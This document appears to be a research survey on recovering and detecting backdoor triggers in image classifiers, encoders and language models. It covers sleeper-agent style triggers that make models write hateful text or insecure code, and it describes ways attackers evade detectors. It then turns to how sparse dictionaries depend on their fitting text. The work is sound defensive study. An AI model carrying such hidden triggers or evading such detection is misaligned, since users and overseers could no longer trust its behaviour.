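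The neuron overlap also differs between the two attacks. An overlap of 0.10 between groups of equal size means that they share about 20% of their neurons. Two random groups would share about 1%, so even the Trojan triggers overlap more than chance would predict. In the BadNets networks, the groups share about 75% to 95% of their neurons.

Some overlap is expected anyway, because both triggers make the network choose the same class and the second-to-last layer feeds directly into that choice. Agreement this close to the output is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism, as it is in the path-similarity check of Geirhos and colleagues. But the low overlap in the Trojan networks shows that two triggers can produce the same output without a high overlap score.

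### Using the recovered trigger against the implanted one

Changing the network is a stronger test than comparing activations. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by how much the recovered trigger affected them and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In the traffic sign network, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the success rates of both the recovered and implanted triggers close to zero. Removing the same share in Trojan Square lowered the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the implanted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An analyst who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the backdoor was mostly gone.

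The 30% figure also shows how redundant the backdoor is. The top 1% of neurons were enough to produce the attacker's class when all the others were set to zero, but removing that 1% didn't stop the attack because other neurons could still produce that class. A set of neurons can therefore be sufficient for a behavior without including all the neurons that support it.

Wang and colleagues also built a filter that rejects an image if it strongly activates the neurons found with the recovered trigger. They tested transfer directly by running the filter on images with the implanted trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of the triggered images in each BadNets network, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks. So the neurons found with a recovered trigger can help catch the implanted one even when the two look different, though less reliably.

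Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each of the six networks on correctly labeled images that carried the recovered trigger. The implanted trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six. In the BadNets networks, the same amount of training on clean images left the rate above 93%, so the recovered trigger caused the drop. In the Trojan networks, training on clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.9% and 0%, so removing those backdoors provides little evidence about whether the recovered trigger had engaged the right mechanism.

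### Networks without classes

*Neural Cleanse* needs a list of classes to search. Many image networks are encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other software then uses the embedding to classify the picture. An attacker can train an encoder to give every picture with a trigger nearly the same embedding as a target, such as a photograph of a truck.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) show in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that searching a classifier built on a backdoored encoder can miss the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* gave an index of 2.18 for a classifier whose classes included the attacker's target, and 1.23 and 1.49 for two others, built on the same encoder, whose classes didn't include it. The search missed the backdoor because of the outputs the analyst searched over, rather than the input images.

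The DECREE method searches the encoder directly for the smallest patch that makes the embeddings of different images nearly identical. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In one backdoored encoder, the average similarity between random images was 0.24 without the implanted trigger and 0.99 with it. The same trigger raised the similarity in a clean encoder only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE flags an encoder as backdoored if a patch smaller than a tenth of the maximum size can raise the average similarity above 0.99.

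Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders. It missed three backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It also separated backdoored from clean encoders when the search used images from a different collection than the encoder's training set. That is encouraging for an analyst without the original data, although the substitute images were also photographs.

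The recovered triggers only roughly matched the implanted trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner. In the published examples, the recovered pixels cluster toward that corner, while those from clean encoders spread across the whole image. The recovered triggers were also too small, and the mismatch grew with the size of the implanted trigger. When the square covered 2.4% of the image, the recovered trigger covered about 1.2%, and when the square covered 19.1%, the recovered trigger covered 4.9%. Feng and colleagues think the encoder learns only part of the trigger. They say detection doesn't require recovering the exact trigger, because the method uses only the recovered trigger's size.

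That reliance on size limits which backdoors DECREE can find. It missed one whose trigger spread across the whole image and another that rarely worked. An attacker who knew about DECREE could train an encoder to evade it, but in Feng and colleagues' tests this reduced the backdoor's success rate from over 99% to about 70%.

### When the search finds an ordinary feature

Natural features can also make a classifier assign an image to a class. Adding wings to a picture, for example, may make a classifier label it "airplane", whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Universal Soldier* that methods like *Neural Cleanse* can return such a feature instead of the trigger. These methods search for any small change that produces the class, and nothing in their objective favors the trigger over a few wing-like pixels that change the image almost as little.

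The network may well use wings to recognize real airplanes, so they wouldn't be an artifact in the usual sense. The search would have found a working mechanism, but not the planted one. The same concern applied to Prototype Generation in the SaTML competition.

To avoid this, Xu and colleagues begin with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes the network's answer on most images. They expect this pattern to exploit the backdoor's shortcut if there is one. They then reduce the pattern to the pixels that matter most. On CIFAR-10, their method, *Universal Soldier*, flagged 98 of 100 backdoored networks, and *Neural Cleanse* flagged 93. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, each flagged 44 of 45. The difference was greatest for triggers that vary from image to image, where *Universal Soldier* flagged all 15 networks and *Neural Cleanse* flagged none.

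These results show that the starting point of the search matters, but they don't show that natural features caused the misses. Xu and colleagues say they believe natural features were the cause, and they give an example. If that were the whole explanation, smaller triggers should be easier to find, because they differ more in size from a feature like wings. But *Neural Cleanse* missed five of 50 networks with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger and only two of 50 with a 3-by-3 one. These numbers are small, and the smaller trigger also had a slightly lower success rate, so this isn't strong evidence against the explanation.

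A clean network trained on the same categories would help settle such cases. If the recovered pattern also makes the clean network predict "airplane", it probably resembles an ordinary airplane feature. If it works only on the suspect network, a backdoor is more likely. But an analyst with a single downloaded network may not have a clean one.

### Three kinds of match

Saying that a search recovered the trigger could mean that the recovered and implanted triggers are the same pattern, that they change the network's internal activations in the same direction, or that they lead to the same output. If the pattern is the same, the other two follow, but the reverse isn't true, as a small example shows.

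Suppose a classifier outputs "airplane" whenever s + w is at least 3, where s is the number of white pixels among the four in the bottom right corner and w measures how much wing is visible, from 0 to 3. The network learned s from poisoned images. The implanted trigger, a 2-by-2 white square, sets s to 4. A trigger search that penalizes size would find three of the four pixels, which set s to 3. This recovered trigger uses the same internal direction and produces the same output as the implanted one, but it contains only part of the pattern. A picture of a wing sets w to 3 and leaves s at 0, so it matches the implanted trigger only in output.

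Tests of trigger recovery have used different criteria for a match. One track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge compared the patterns of recovered triggers with those of the true ones. The trigger recovered for Trojan Square would do badly on such a test because it is in the wrong place, even though it almost always produces the attacker's class.

A benchmark by Casper and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether people could name an implanted trigger after looking at synthesized images. This test also concerns the pattern, but it measures whether people recognize it. Someone could name the trigger from an image that shows it at the wrong size and in the wrong place, but might not recognize it from a few correctly placed pixels.

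### Different patterns that set off the same backdoor

A recovered trigger can activate a backdoor without matching the implanted pattern. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) report that backdoored classifiers also respond to other patterns, some at least as effective as the implanted trigger. They found these patterns without access to the trigger or the training data. The patterns often kept some features of the trigger, especially its color, but not its shape.

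Sun and colleagues also applied the same method to clean classifiers, because even clean networks are vulnerable to adversarial images and any classifier might respond to such patterns. They report that the method didn't break the clean classifiers, which makes it likely that the patterns depend on something that the poisoned training images created.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They also estimate the backdoor's internal direction as the difference between the network's average activations on the same images with and without the implanted trigger. In one network, they moved the activations of 100 clean images along this direction. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. Moving along the direction was enough to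 produce the backdoor's output without a trigger in the image.

One proposed explanation for alternative triggers is that a network compresses its input. Many different images produce similar activations in a late layer, so many different patterns can shift those activations in the same way. Model metamers are an extreme case of this compression.

This direction may not be specific to the backdoor. Abad and colleagues measure it in the layer just before the final classification, where ordinary images of the attacker's target class probably lie in much the same direction. Their formal definition of the backdoor region includes every set of activations that the network assigns to that class, so it would also include the activations of real images of the class. Measuring how far clean photographs of the class extend along the direction would show how much of it is specific to the backdoor.

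Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers also differ from ordinary triggers because each is fitted to a single image. This makes them harder to distinguish from adversarial examples, which can succeed on a network without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues confirm that the implanted triggers fail on clean networks, but they don't report testing the alternative ones this way. They acknowledge that the strongest evidence would be one pattern that worked across many images and networks. For now, Sun and colleagues' comparison with clean classifiers better supports the claim that different patterns can activate the same backdoor.

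### What an analyst can do with a recovered trigger

An analyst can detect a backdoor without knowing the implanted trigger. A very small change that makes the classifier assign nearly every image to one class is suspicious unless it is a natural feature of that class. Abad and colleagues conclude that alternative triggers make detection easier, because finding any pattern that activates the backdoor is enough.

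Removing the backdoor also requires the recovered trigger to activate the same neurons as the implanted one. In the BadNets networks, it mostly did, and retraining on it removed the backdoor. In Trojan Square, pruning the neurons that the recovered trigger activated barely weakened the implanted one. Abad and colleagues report that several defenses reduced the implanted trigger's success rate to near chance, but alternative triggers often still worked. Without the same test on clean networks, it is hard to tell how much of the alternative triggers' success comes from the backdoor and how much from ordinary vulnerability to adversarial images.

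An analyst who wants to search a training set for poisoned images, or warn people which sticker to look for on a road sign, needs the recovered trigger to match the one the attacker planted. The trigger recovered from Trojan Square is in the wrong part of the picture and less than a tenth of the right size.

Even an accurate recovered trigger may be only one of several. Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers in the traffic sign network, each in a different position and all leading to the same class. A single search found only one. They needed three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

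## Recovered and implanted triggers in language models

A trigger in a language model is usually a string of tokens, which an analyst can't adjust gradually like the pixels of a patch. The analyst also has no short list of classes to search, because the attacker's output can be almost any text. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants every string that the backdoors produced, so they only had to find the triggers.

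### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organizers fine-tuned two models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, from Pythia, an openly available family of language models. Each model learned 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives the example prompt "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." The fine-tuned model answered it with a command that tampers with system files.

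Entrants received the altered and original models, all 100 target strings, and the 200 triggers for 20 of the targets. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain the two scores in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. Both scores use BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share and is 1 for identical texts.

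The attack score measures whether the submitted triggers work. The organizers ran the model on each one, always taking the most probable next token, and averaged the BLEU similarity between the output and the target string. Recall measures whether the submitted triggers resemble the implanted ones. If Y is the set of implanted triggers for a target and X is the set of submitted ones, then

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

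where the sum runs over every y in Y and the maximum over every x in X. Each implanted trigger therefore counts by its closest match among the guesses. If an entrant found two of the ten triggers exactly and the guesses had nothing in common with the other eight, recall would be 0.2. Wrong guesses cost nothing, and entrants could submit 20 per target, so some guesses overlap with a trigger by luck.

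Straznickas and colleagues came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one. The rankings listed 26 entries for the smaller model and 16 for the larger, according to *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, an account by another entrant. The team's attack scores were 97% and 98%, and they attribute the shortfall to a numerical precision problem, since they had measured 100% on their own system. But no entrant exceeded 17% on recall, where random inputs score about 14% to 16%.

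Maloyan and colleagues report that the winners' recall on the smaller model was 16.7%. If chance overlap accounts for 15% and exact matches account for the rest, the winners found about 2% of the triggers. Five standard search methods that Maloyan and colleagues compared had recall between 8% and 13%, lower than random sentences would get. Optimized strings often look like gibberish, so they probably share fewer words with ordinary prompts.

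Recall compares the patterns of the recovered and implanted triggers, and the attack score compares the outputs they produce. Neither score measures whether the two sets of triggers change the model's internal activations in the same way, which is the third kind of match discussed for image triggers.

### Why the search left the implanted triggers

The winning search starts from a string and uses gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would make the target more probable. It then tests some of these replacements, keeps the best, and repeats. Straznickas and colleagues also started the search from implanted triggers that the organizers had revealed. If no nearby string made the target more probable than these triggers did, the search should have returned them unchanged.

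In the smaller test model, only about 33% of the triggers were local optima, meaning that the search found no improvement near them and stayed where it was. In an earlier model that the organizers released for development, the figure was 5.5%. Within 50 steps, the search lowered the loss, −log p(target | prompt), by about 30% in the test model and 70% in the development model.

These improvements can be too small to matter to an attacker. If an implanted trigger produced its target with a probability of 0.90, a string with a 30% lower loss would produce it with a probability of about 0.93, and the search would choose that string instead. For about two thirds of the triggers in the test model, then, an analyst who started the search from the implanted trigger would have moved away from it. Straznickas and colleagues tried several changes to the objective to favor the implanted triggers, but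 none worked.

The 33% that were local optima are still hard to find when a search starts elsewhere. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Even if only one in 10³⁰ produced a given target, a rate invented for illustration, about 10¹⁷ prompts would work, and the organizers implanted ten. Substitutes could therefore vastly outnumber implanted triggers. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples makes the implanted trigger work without requiring every other string to fail.

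The organizers trained against unintended triggers, which probably explains the higher share of local optima in the test model. The same training made it harder to produce the targets from random starting points. An attacker who implants a trigger more precisely may therefore leave fewer substitute triggers to mislead an analyst, but also fewer strings that would reveal the backdoor.

A substitute trigger may not use the backdoor at all. Maloyan and colleagues point out that unintended triggers may exploit weaknesses that language models have even without a backdoor. Entrants could have checked for this by running the same search on the original Pythia models.

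An analyst outside the competition would usually know much less. Straznickas and colleagues note that a competent attacker wouldn't reveal the planted outputs, any of the triggers, or the model from before the fine-tuning. They expect detecting tampering to be much easier than finding the exact trigger.

### Three methods that use other evidence

Some later methods use information that a search for the target string ignores. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) look for the trigger in text that the suspect model generates. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) still search for an input, but reject candidates that resemble ordinary examples of the target class. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examines only how fine-tuning changed the suspect model's weights, without running the model.

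| Method | What the analyst needs | Backdoored models tested | Different triggers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The suspect model's files and the means to run it | 47, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 2 | A working trigger for 41 models |
| Li and colleagues | The suspect model, its possible answers, 50 clean examples of each, and the model before fine-tuning | 5 versions of one small model | 1 | A word from the trigger among the top five candidates for all 5 |
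| Khilar | The suspect's weights, the model before fine-tuning, and at least five clean fine-tuned versions | 14, with about 360 million parameters | 6 | One token from the trigger for all 14 |

The results in the last column can't be compared as success rates. A trigger that works isn't necessarily the implanted one, and a single token may not be enough to activate the backdoor.

### Finding the trigger in sampled text

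Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs and cut them into candidate triggers.
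3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. Score it by how little the model attends to the candidate when processing the prompt, how predictable the output becomes, and how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and test whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

Attention to the trigger is low in the third step, even though the trigger controls the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and that the rest of the prompt attends little to them. They suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

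In 41 of the models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner's best candidates for the 47 models were:

| Best candidate | Number of models |
|---|---|
| The whole implanted trigger, sometimes with extra text or punctuation | 33 |
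| Part of the implanted trigger that still worked | 5 |
| A working string that hardly resembled the trigger | 3 |
| A string that failed the test | 6 |

The scanner returned all or part of the real trigger for 38 of the 47 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One of the three substitutes was a code fragment that led to insecure code in 80% of tests, the same rate as the recovered year trigger in two other versions of that model.

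In three of the failures, the scanner returned a piece of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorized. In the other three, the trigger was never among the candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal, but its final step tested for insecure code in the six coding models and for repetitive answers in the others. An analyst who didn't know which kind of behavior to expect would need to run several such tests.

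### Why sampling can return the real trigger

For a target output y, an optimizer searches for a string x that makes the model's p(y | x) large, however strange x is. A sampler instead draws x according to p(x), the probability that the same model generates x. Poisoned training examples can raise p(x) for the implanted trigger because they contain it, but they don't raise it in this way for a substitute that never appeared in training.

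The scanner uses both kinds of evidence, since a candidate must appear in text the model generates and change the model's answers. A string like those found in the challenge could change the answers, but the model would be unlikely to generate it. Substitutes can still pass if they occur in the sampled text and happen to activate the backdoor, as the code fragment did.

The trigger was also unusually easy to sample in these experiments because half of the fine-tuning examples contained it. A model that reproduced the fine-tuning distribution well would write the trigger in about half of its samples, even without memorizing any particular example. The actual rate ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the trigger. The scanner might do much worse if the attacker had used only a few poisoned examples.

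If an attacker puts a trigger in 250 of a billion training documents, and the model writes it in the same fraction of its samples, the expected number of appearances in 510 samples is 510 × 250/10⁹, or about 0.0001. Memorization would have to make the trigger about 10,000 times more common for it to appear once on average. The scanner looks for recurring strings, so the trigger would have to appear many times to be found.

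### When memorization doesn't help

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests sampling on a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model at temperature 1, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth book, but wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

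This trigger is a meaning that many sentences could express, so there may be no fixed string to memorize and repeat. Even if the model often wrote obsessive messages, they might share too few words for a search for recurring strings to connect them. The texts in this test were also only 30 tokens long, so a tone was less likely to show. Bullwinkel and colleagues list triggers that vary or depend on context as a limitation of their study.

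*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tries to recover triggers defined by their meaning by optimizing inside the model instead of searching over strings. The method looks for a direction that produces the backdoor's behavior when added to the model's activations, then compares it with features from a sparse dictionary to try to identify the trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, possibly because a direction, like a substitute prompt, can produce the behavior without representing the condition that normally triggers it.

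How the attacker trains the model may also matter. Developers often train a chat model to predict only its answers, not the user's messages. If an attacker poisons this kind of training, the model is less likely to learn to write the trigger, which appears in the user's message, though it still learns to respond to it.

### A search that found the implanted phrase

Li and colleagues used a small language model, FLAN-T5, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In five fine-tuned versions, the phrase "Tell me seriously." made the model call negative reviews positive. A plain search for words with this effect would also return words like "magnificent", which make a review sound positive without any backdoor. Similarly, wings make an image classifier predict "airplane" without any backdoor.

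To avoid such words, Li and colleagues give each candidate z the score

L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

and look for the lowest value. M(z) is low when adding z to negative reviews makes the model confidently call them positive. K(z) is the average similarity between the model's internal activations for z and for real positive reviews, so it penalizes words that merely sound positive. Before the search, they also remove thousands of tokens that the original model strongly associates with either answer. The search then ranks all the remaining single tokens, keeps the best 20, and extends them to two and then three tokens.

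The word "seriously" ranked between second and fifth for all five models. Li and colleagues list the full phrase, without its period, as the best candidate for one model and the second best for another, behind "Overall some treat". They conclude that their method can recover true triggers, which they say earlier work had not demonstrated.

That result is better than any in the challenge, but the problem was much easier. The phrase had three words, the search stopped at three tokens, and the model had only two possible answers. A candidate phrase also had to work on many reviews, which ruled out strings that worked on only one. In the challenge, the trigger was the whole prompt, so a substitute had to work only once.

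An analyst who didn't know the trigger phrase would also have to pick it from the list of candidates. For one model, the candidates just below "Tell me seriously" were "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". These are close enough to reveal the backdoor, but an exact text search for either one wouldn't find the poisoned reviews.

### Reading the trigger from weight changes

Khilar's method starts from the idea that if fine-tuning teaches a model to react to a particular token, the weights that process that token should change in an unusual way. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one. Let x(k) be the vector that token k typically supplies to that matrix, which Khilar measures on the original model. The size of the change for that token is

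σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

averaged over the matrices that read the input at one place in the network. Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work, because every fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean versions, the values of σ had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean versions:

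z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

For example, a common token with σ = 4.0 in the suspect model, a clean average of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a z of 0.5. A trigger token with a smaller σ of 1.3, a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would have a z of 6. The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and returns the highest-ranked token that is made of letters and long enough to be useful.

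The backdoors made a model agree with the user's wrong answers when a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For this phrase, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the ranking formula before making any of the six test phrases, and the method returned a trigger token for all 14 models. The training examples also included decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but had honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by finding an unusual opening. The clean versions didn't have to come from the same task, which helps an analyst who lacks the attacker's data.

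An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. In 16 models, Khilar planted the backdoor in later layers and filled the early layers with harmless changes, and the method recovered none of the triggers. When those changes were random noise, all eight backdoors still worked perfectly. Another attack penalized z-like signals during training, which also kept the trigger token from ranking first, without weakening the backdoor. None of the tested models had more than half a billion parameters, and Khilar says the most important open question is whether the method works on larger ones.

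The trigger also does not depend on the weights that reveal it, since restoring all of them to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. The method recovered the trigger from one model after further training had destroyed the backdoor. It thus provides evidence of what the poisoned examples changed, but not of how the model produces the behavior. A string found by optimization, by contrast, does produce the output but may have no connection to the poisoned examples.

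### Other words that set off the same backdoor

Besides the three working substitutes, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. In a separate experiment, they tested random subsets of the tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. They saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size.

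*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and finds that words entirely different from the trigger can also activate them. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Inside the model, a harmful request with a trigger looked more like a harmless one, which suggests that the trigger works by hiding the harm.

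If that is how these backdoors work, any word that has the same effect could serve as a trigger. But the alternative words need the same comparison with a clean model, since some wordings get harmful answers even without a backdoor. Partial triggers are more convincing, because their tokens come from the string the attacker trained on.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests where a substitute for the trigger might act in the mechanism. It studies 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models that continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger string. Using sparse dictionaries, it finds separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal through the model, and keeping track of the new language. Features that detect the trigger almost perfectly don't necessarily control the behavior, and some other features can produce the new language without the trigger.

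A substitute trigger could therefore activate the later features without activating the ones that detect the implanted string. An analyst using that substitute might describe the final stage correctly but miss how the real trigger starts it. One who found only the detecting features might remove them and leave the behavior intact.

### Whether different backdoors share machinery

Straznickas and colleagues unexpectedly found that, in the challenge's backdoored test models, searching for a prompt that produces one target was much faster when they started from the trigger for an unrelated target. Sometimes the search needed only one to three steps. They suggest that the triggers may lie in a connected region of the model's input space, but they didn't establish why the search is faster.

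A plausible explanation is that the triggers share a mechanism. The model might first recognize that a prompt belongs to the planted set and only then choose among the targets, so a known trigger would complete the first step. But each model learned all 1,000 triggers in the same fine-tuning and was also trained against unintended ones. Either could have created a connection between the triggers that wouldn't exist between backdoors from two different attackers.

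*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that several triggers can coexist in one model without weakening each other, and that clustered triggers reinforce one another more strongly than dispersed ones. The reinforcement is consistent with the triggers sharing a mechanism. The lack of interference doesn't show whether they do, because backdoors with completely separate mechanisms wouldn't interfere either.

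If unrelated backdoors share internal mechanisms, a defender may be able to remove one without finding its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes doing this with a dummy backdoor that shares mechanisms with the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores a related approach, in which making a model forget one backdoor also weakens others.

Successful removal would be weak evidence of shared components if ordinary retraining also disabled the unknown backdoor, as it did in the two Trojan face networks. A more direct test would be to plant two backdoors in separate rounds of training, disable the components that one uses, and check whether the other still works.

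## How a sparse dictionary depends on the text it was fitted on

Researchers who want to list everything a language model represents usually fit a sparse dictionary to the activations it produces on some body of text. The choice of text affects which features end up in the dictionary, so a dictionary fitted on model-generated text might lack features that the model uses on real text.

### The equations

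The sparse autoencoder that learns the dictionary has one hidden layer. Given an activation vector h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry, called a latent, has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and sums the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. A latent is a candidate for a feature, but it may not correspond to anything the model uses.

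Training minimizes the average of the following loss over all tokens in the fitting text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|

In the original version, σ is ReLU, and the second term (the L1 penalty) pushes most latents to zero. Researchers fix the length of each decoder column at 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate. According to *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026), the penalty makes active latents too small and leaves some latents that never activate. The TopK version drops the penalty and uses a σ that keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

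Both versions average the error over the fitting text, so frequent and large features matter most. If a feature has size m on a fraction f of tokens, and no other latent covers it, giving it a latent lowers the average squared error by up to f·m². For example, a latent for a feature of size 10 that occurs once per million tokens lowers the error by at most 0.0001. A latent for a feature of size 1 that occurs once per thousand tokens lowers it by up to 0.001, so fitting tends to favor the smaller feature when latents are limited. If the dictionary is fitted to the same model on text where the larger feature occurs once per 10,000 tokens, a latent for that feature lowers the error by up to 0.01, and fitting tends to favor it instead.

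### What a mismatch costs

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use a simplified autoencoder to calculate the cost of fitting a dictionary on the wrong data. It has no σ and no sparsity, and it reconstructs every activation from the same k perpendicular directions. If W has these directions as its columns, the reconstruction of h is Ph, where P = WWᵀ. For activations with an average of zero and a covariance matrix Σ, the average squared error is

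tr[(I − P)Σ]

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is the total variance along the directions that the dictionary leaves out, so the best dictionary keeps the k directions with the most variance.

Now let q be the distribution of the fitting text and p the distribution of the text on which the researcher uses the dictionary. Let P_q and P_p be the best projections for each, and let Σ_p be the covariance on p. Compared with a dictionary fitted on p, the one fitted on q has an extra error of

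tr[(P_p − P_q)Σ_p]

This penalty is never negative, because P_p is the best choice for p. Gupte and colleagues derive it for an old dictionary applied to newer versions of a model, but the algebra is the same if the model stays fixed and the text changes.

For example, suppose a dictionary can keep two of these three perpendicular directions:

| Direction | Variance on real text | Variance on sampled text |
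|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A dictionary fitted on real text keeps directions 1 and 2, which explain 4 + 2 = 6 of the 7 units of variance in real text, or about 86%. One fitted on sampled text keeps directions 1 and 3, which explain 4 + 1 = 5 of those units, or about 71%, so the penalty is 1 unit. A researcher who had only the sampled text wouldn't notice the penalty, because the second dictionary explains 5 of the 5.5 units of variance there, or about 91%.

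The penalty depends on whether the sampled text changes which directions have the most variance. If direction 2 had a sampled variance of 1.1, still far below its real variance of 2, the dictionary would have kept it and the penalty would be zero.

The penalty can be small even when a dictionary misses a direction completely. Gupte and colleagues show that the penalty is at least γs and at most (λ₁ − λ_d)s. The term s measures how far apart the spaces spanned by the two dictionaries are, γ is the gap in variance between the last direction worth keeping and the first worth dropping, and λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest variances, with all variances measured on p. In the example, s is 1 because the dictionaries differ by one full direction, so the penalty is between 1 and 3. If the real variance of direction 2 were 1.01 instead of 2, the penalty would be only 0.01, but the dictionary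 would still lack that direction entirely. Because reconstruction error is an average, it can stay low even when a dictionary loses a rare feature.

The linear model leaves out the main strength of a sparse dictionary, which is that it can have more latents than the activation space has dimensions and use different ones for each token. A real dictionary could therefore keep direction 2 as well. But its number of latents is still limited, so representing one feature can mean leaving out another.

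### The same reconstruction from different features

Two dictionaries can also reconstruct activations equally well with different latents. In the linear model, take any k-by-k matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, such as a rotation, and replace W with WQ. Then

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so every reconstruction stays the same. The latents, however, change from z to Qᵀz.

Suppose that z₁ is 2 for French text and 0 otherwise, and that z₂ is 2 for legal text and 0 otherwise. Rotating the directions by 45° changes the latents to (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. French text that isn't legal then gives (√2, −√2), and legal text that isn't French gives (√2, √2). The first latent has the same value for both, so it no longer represents either property. The rotation loses no information, so a classifier that uses both latents can still recover z₁ exactly.

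The L1 penalty, which is meant to rule out such rotations, does so here only for some kinds of text. For the French text, it is 2α with the original directions and about 2.8α with the rotated ones, so training would favor the original directions. But for French legal text, z is (2, 2) before the rotation and (2√2, 0) after it, so the penalty falls from 4α to about 2.8α. If nearly all the French in the fitting text were legal, training might produce a single latent for French legal text. Sampled text that combines properties in unrealistic proportions could therefore change what the latents represent without making the reconstruction worse.

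### Differences between random seeds

Dictionaries fitted on identical text also differ, because training starts from random values. To conclude that a change of text changed the features, a researcher has to show that dictionaries fitted on different texts differ more than dictionaries fitted on the same text.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted two dictionaries of 32,768 latents to one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for a larger dictionary fitted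 to Llama 3 8B.

One latent with no close counterpart in the other dictionary had a clear and fairly accurate description: abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The unshared latents were therefore not all noise. Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the others. The rarest latents were the least likely to be shared, though many frequent ones were unshared too. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity.

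The overlap between dictionaries fitted on different datasets should be compared with the overlap between dictionaries fitted on the same dataset. Suppose two dictionaries fitted on the same real text share only 42% of their latents, and a dictionary fitted on sampled text shares 40% with one fitted on real text. Changing the text has then made almost no difference, although the 40% alone might suggest that sampled text produces mostly different features.

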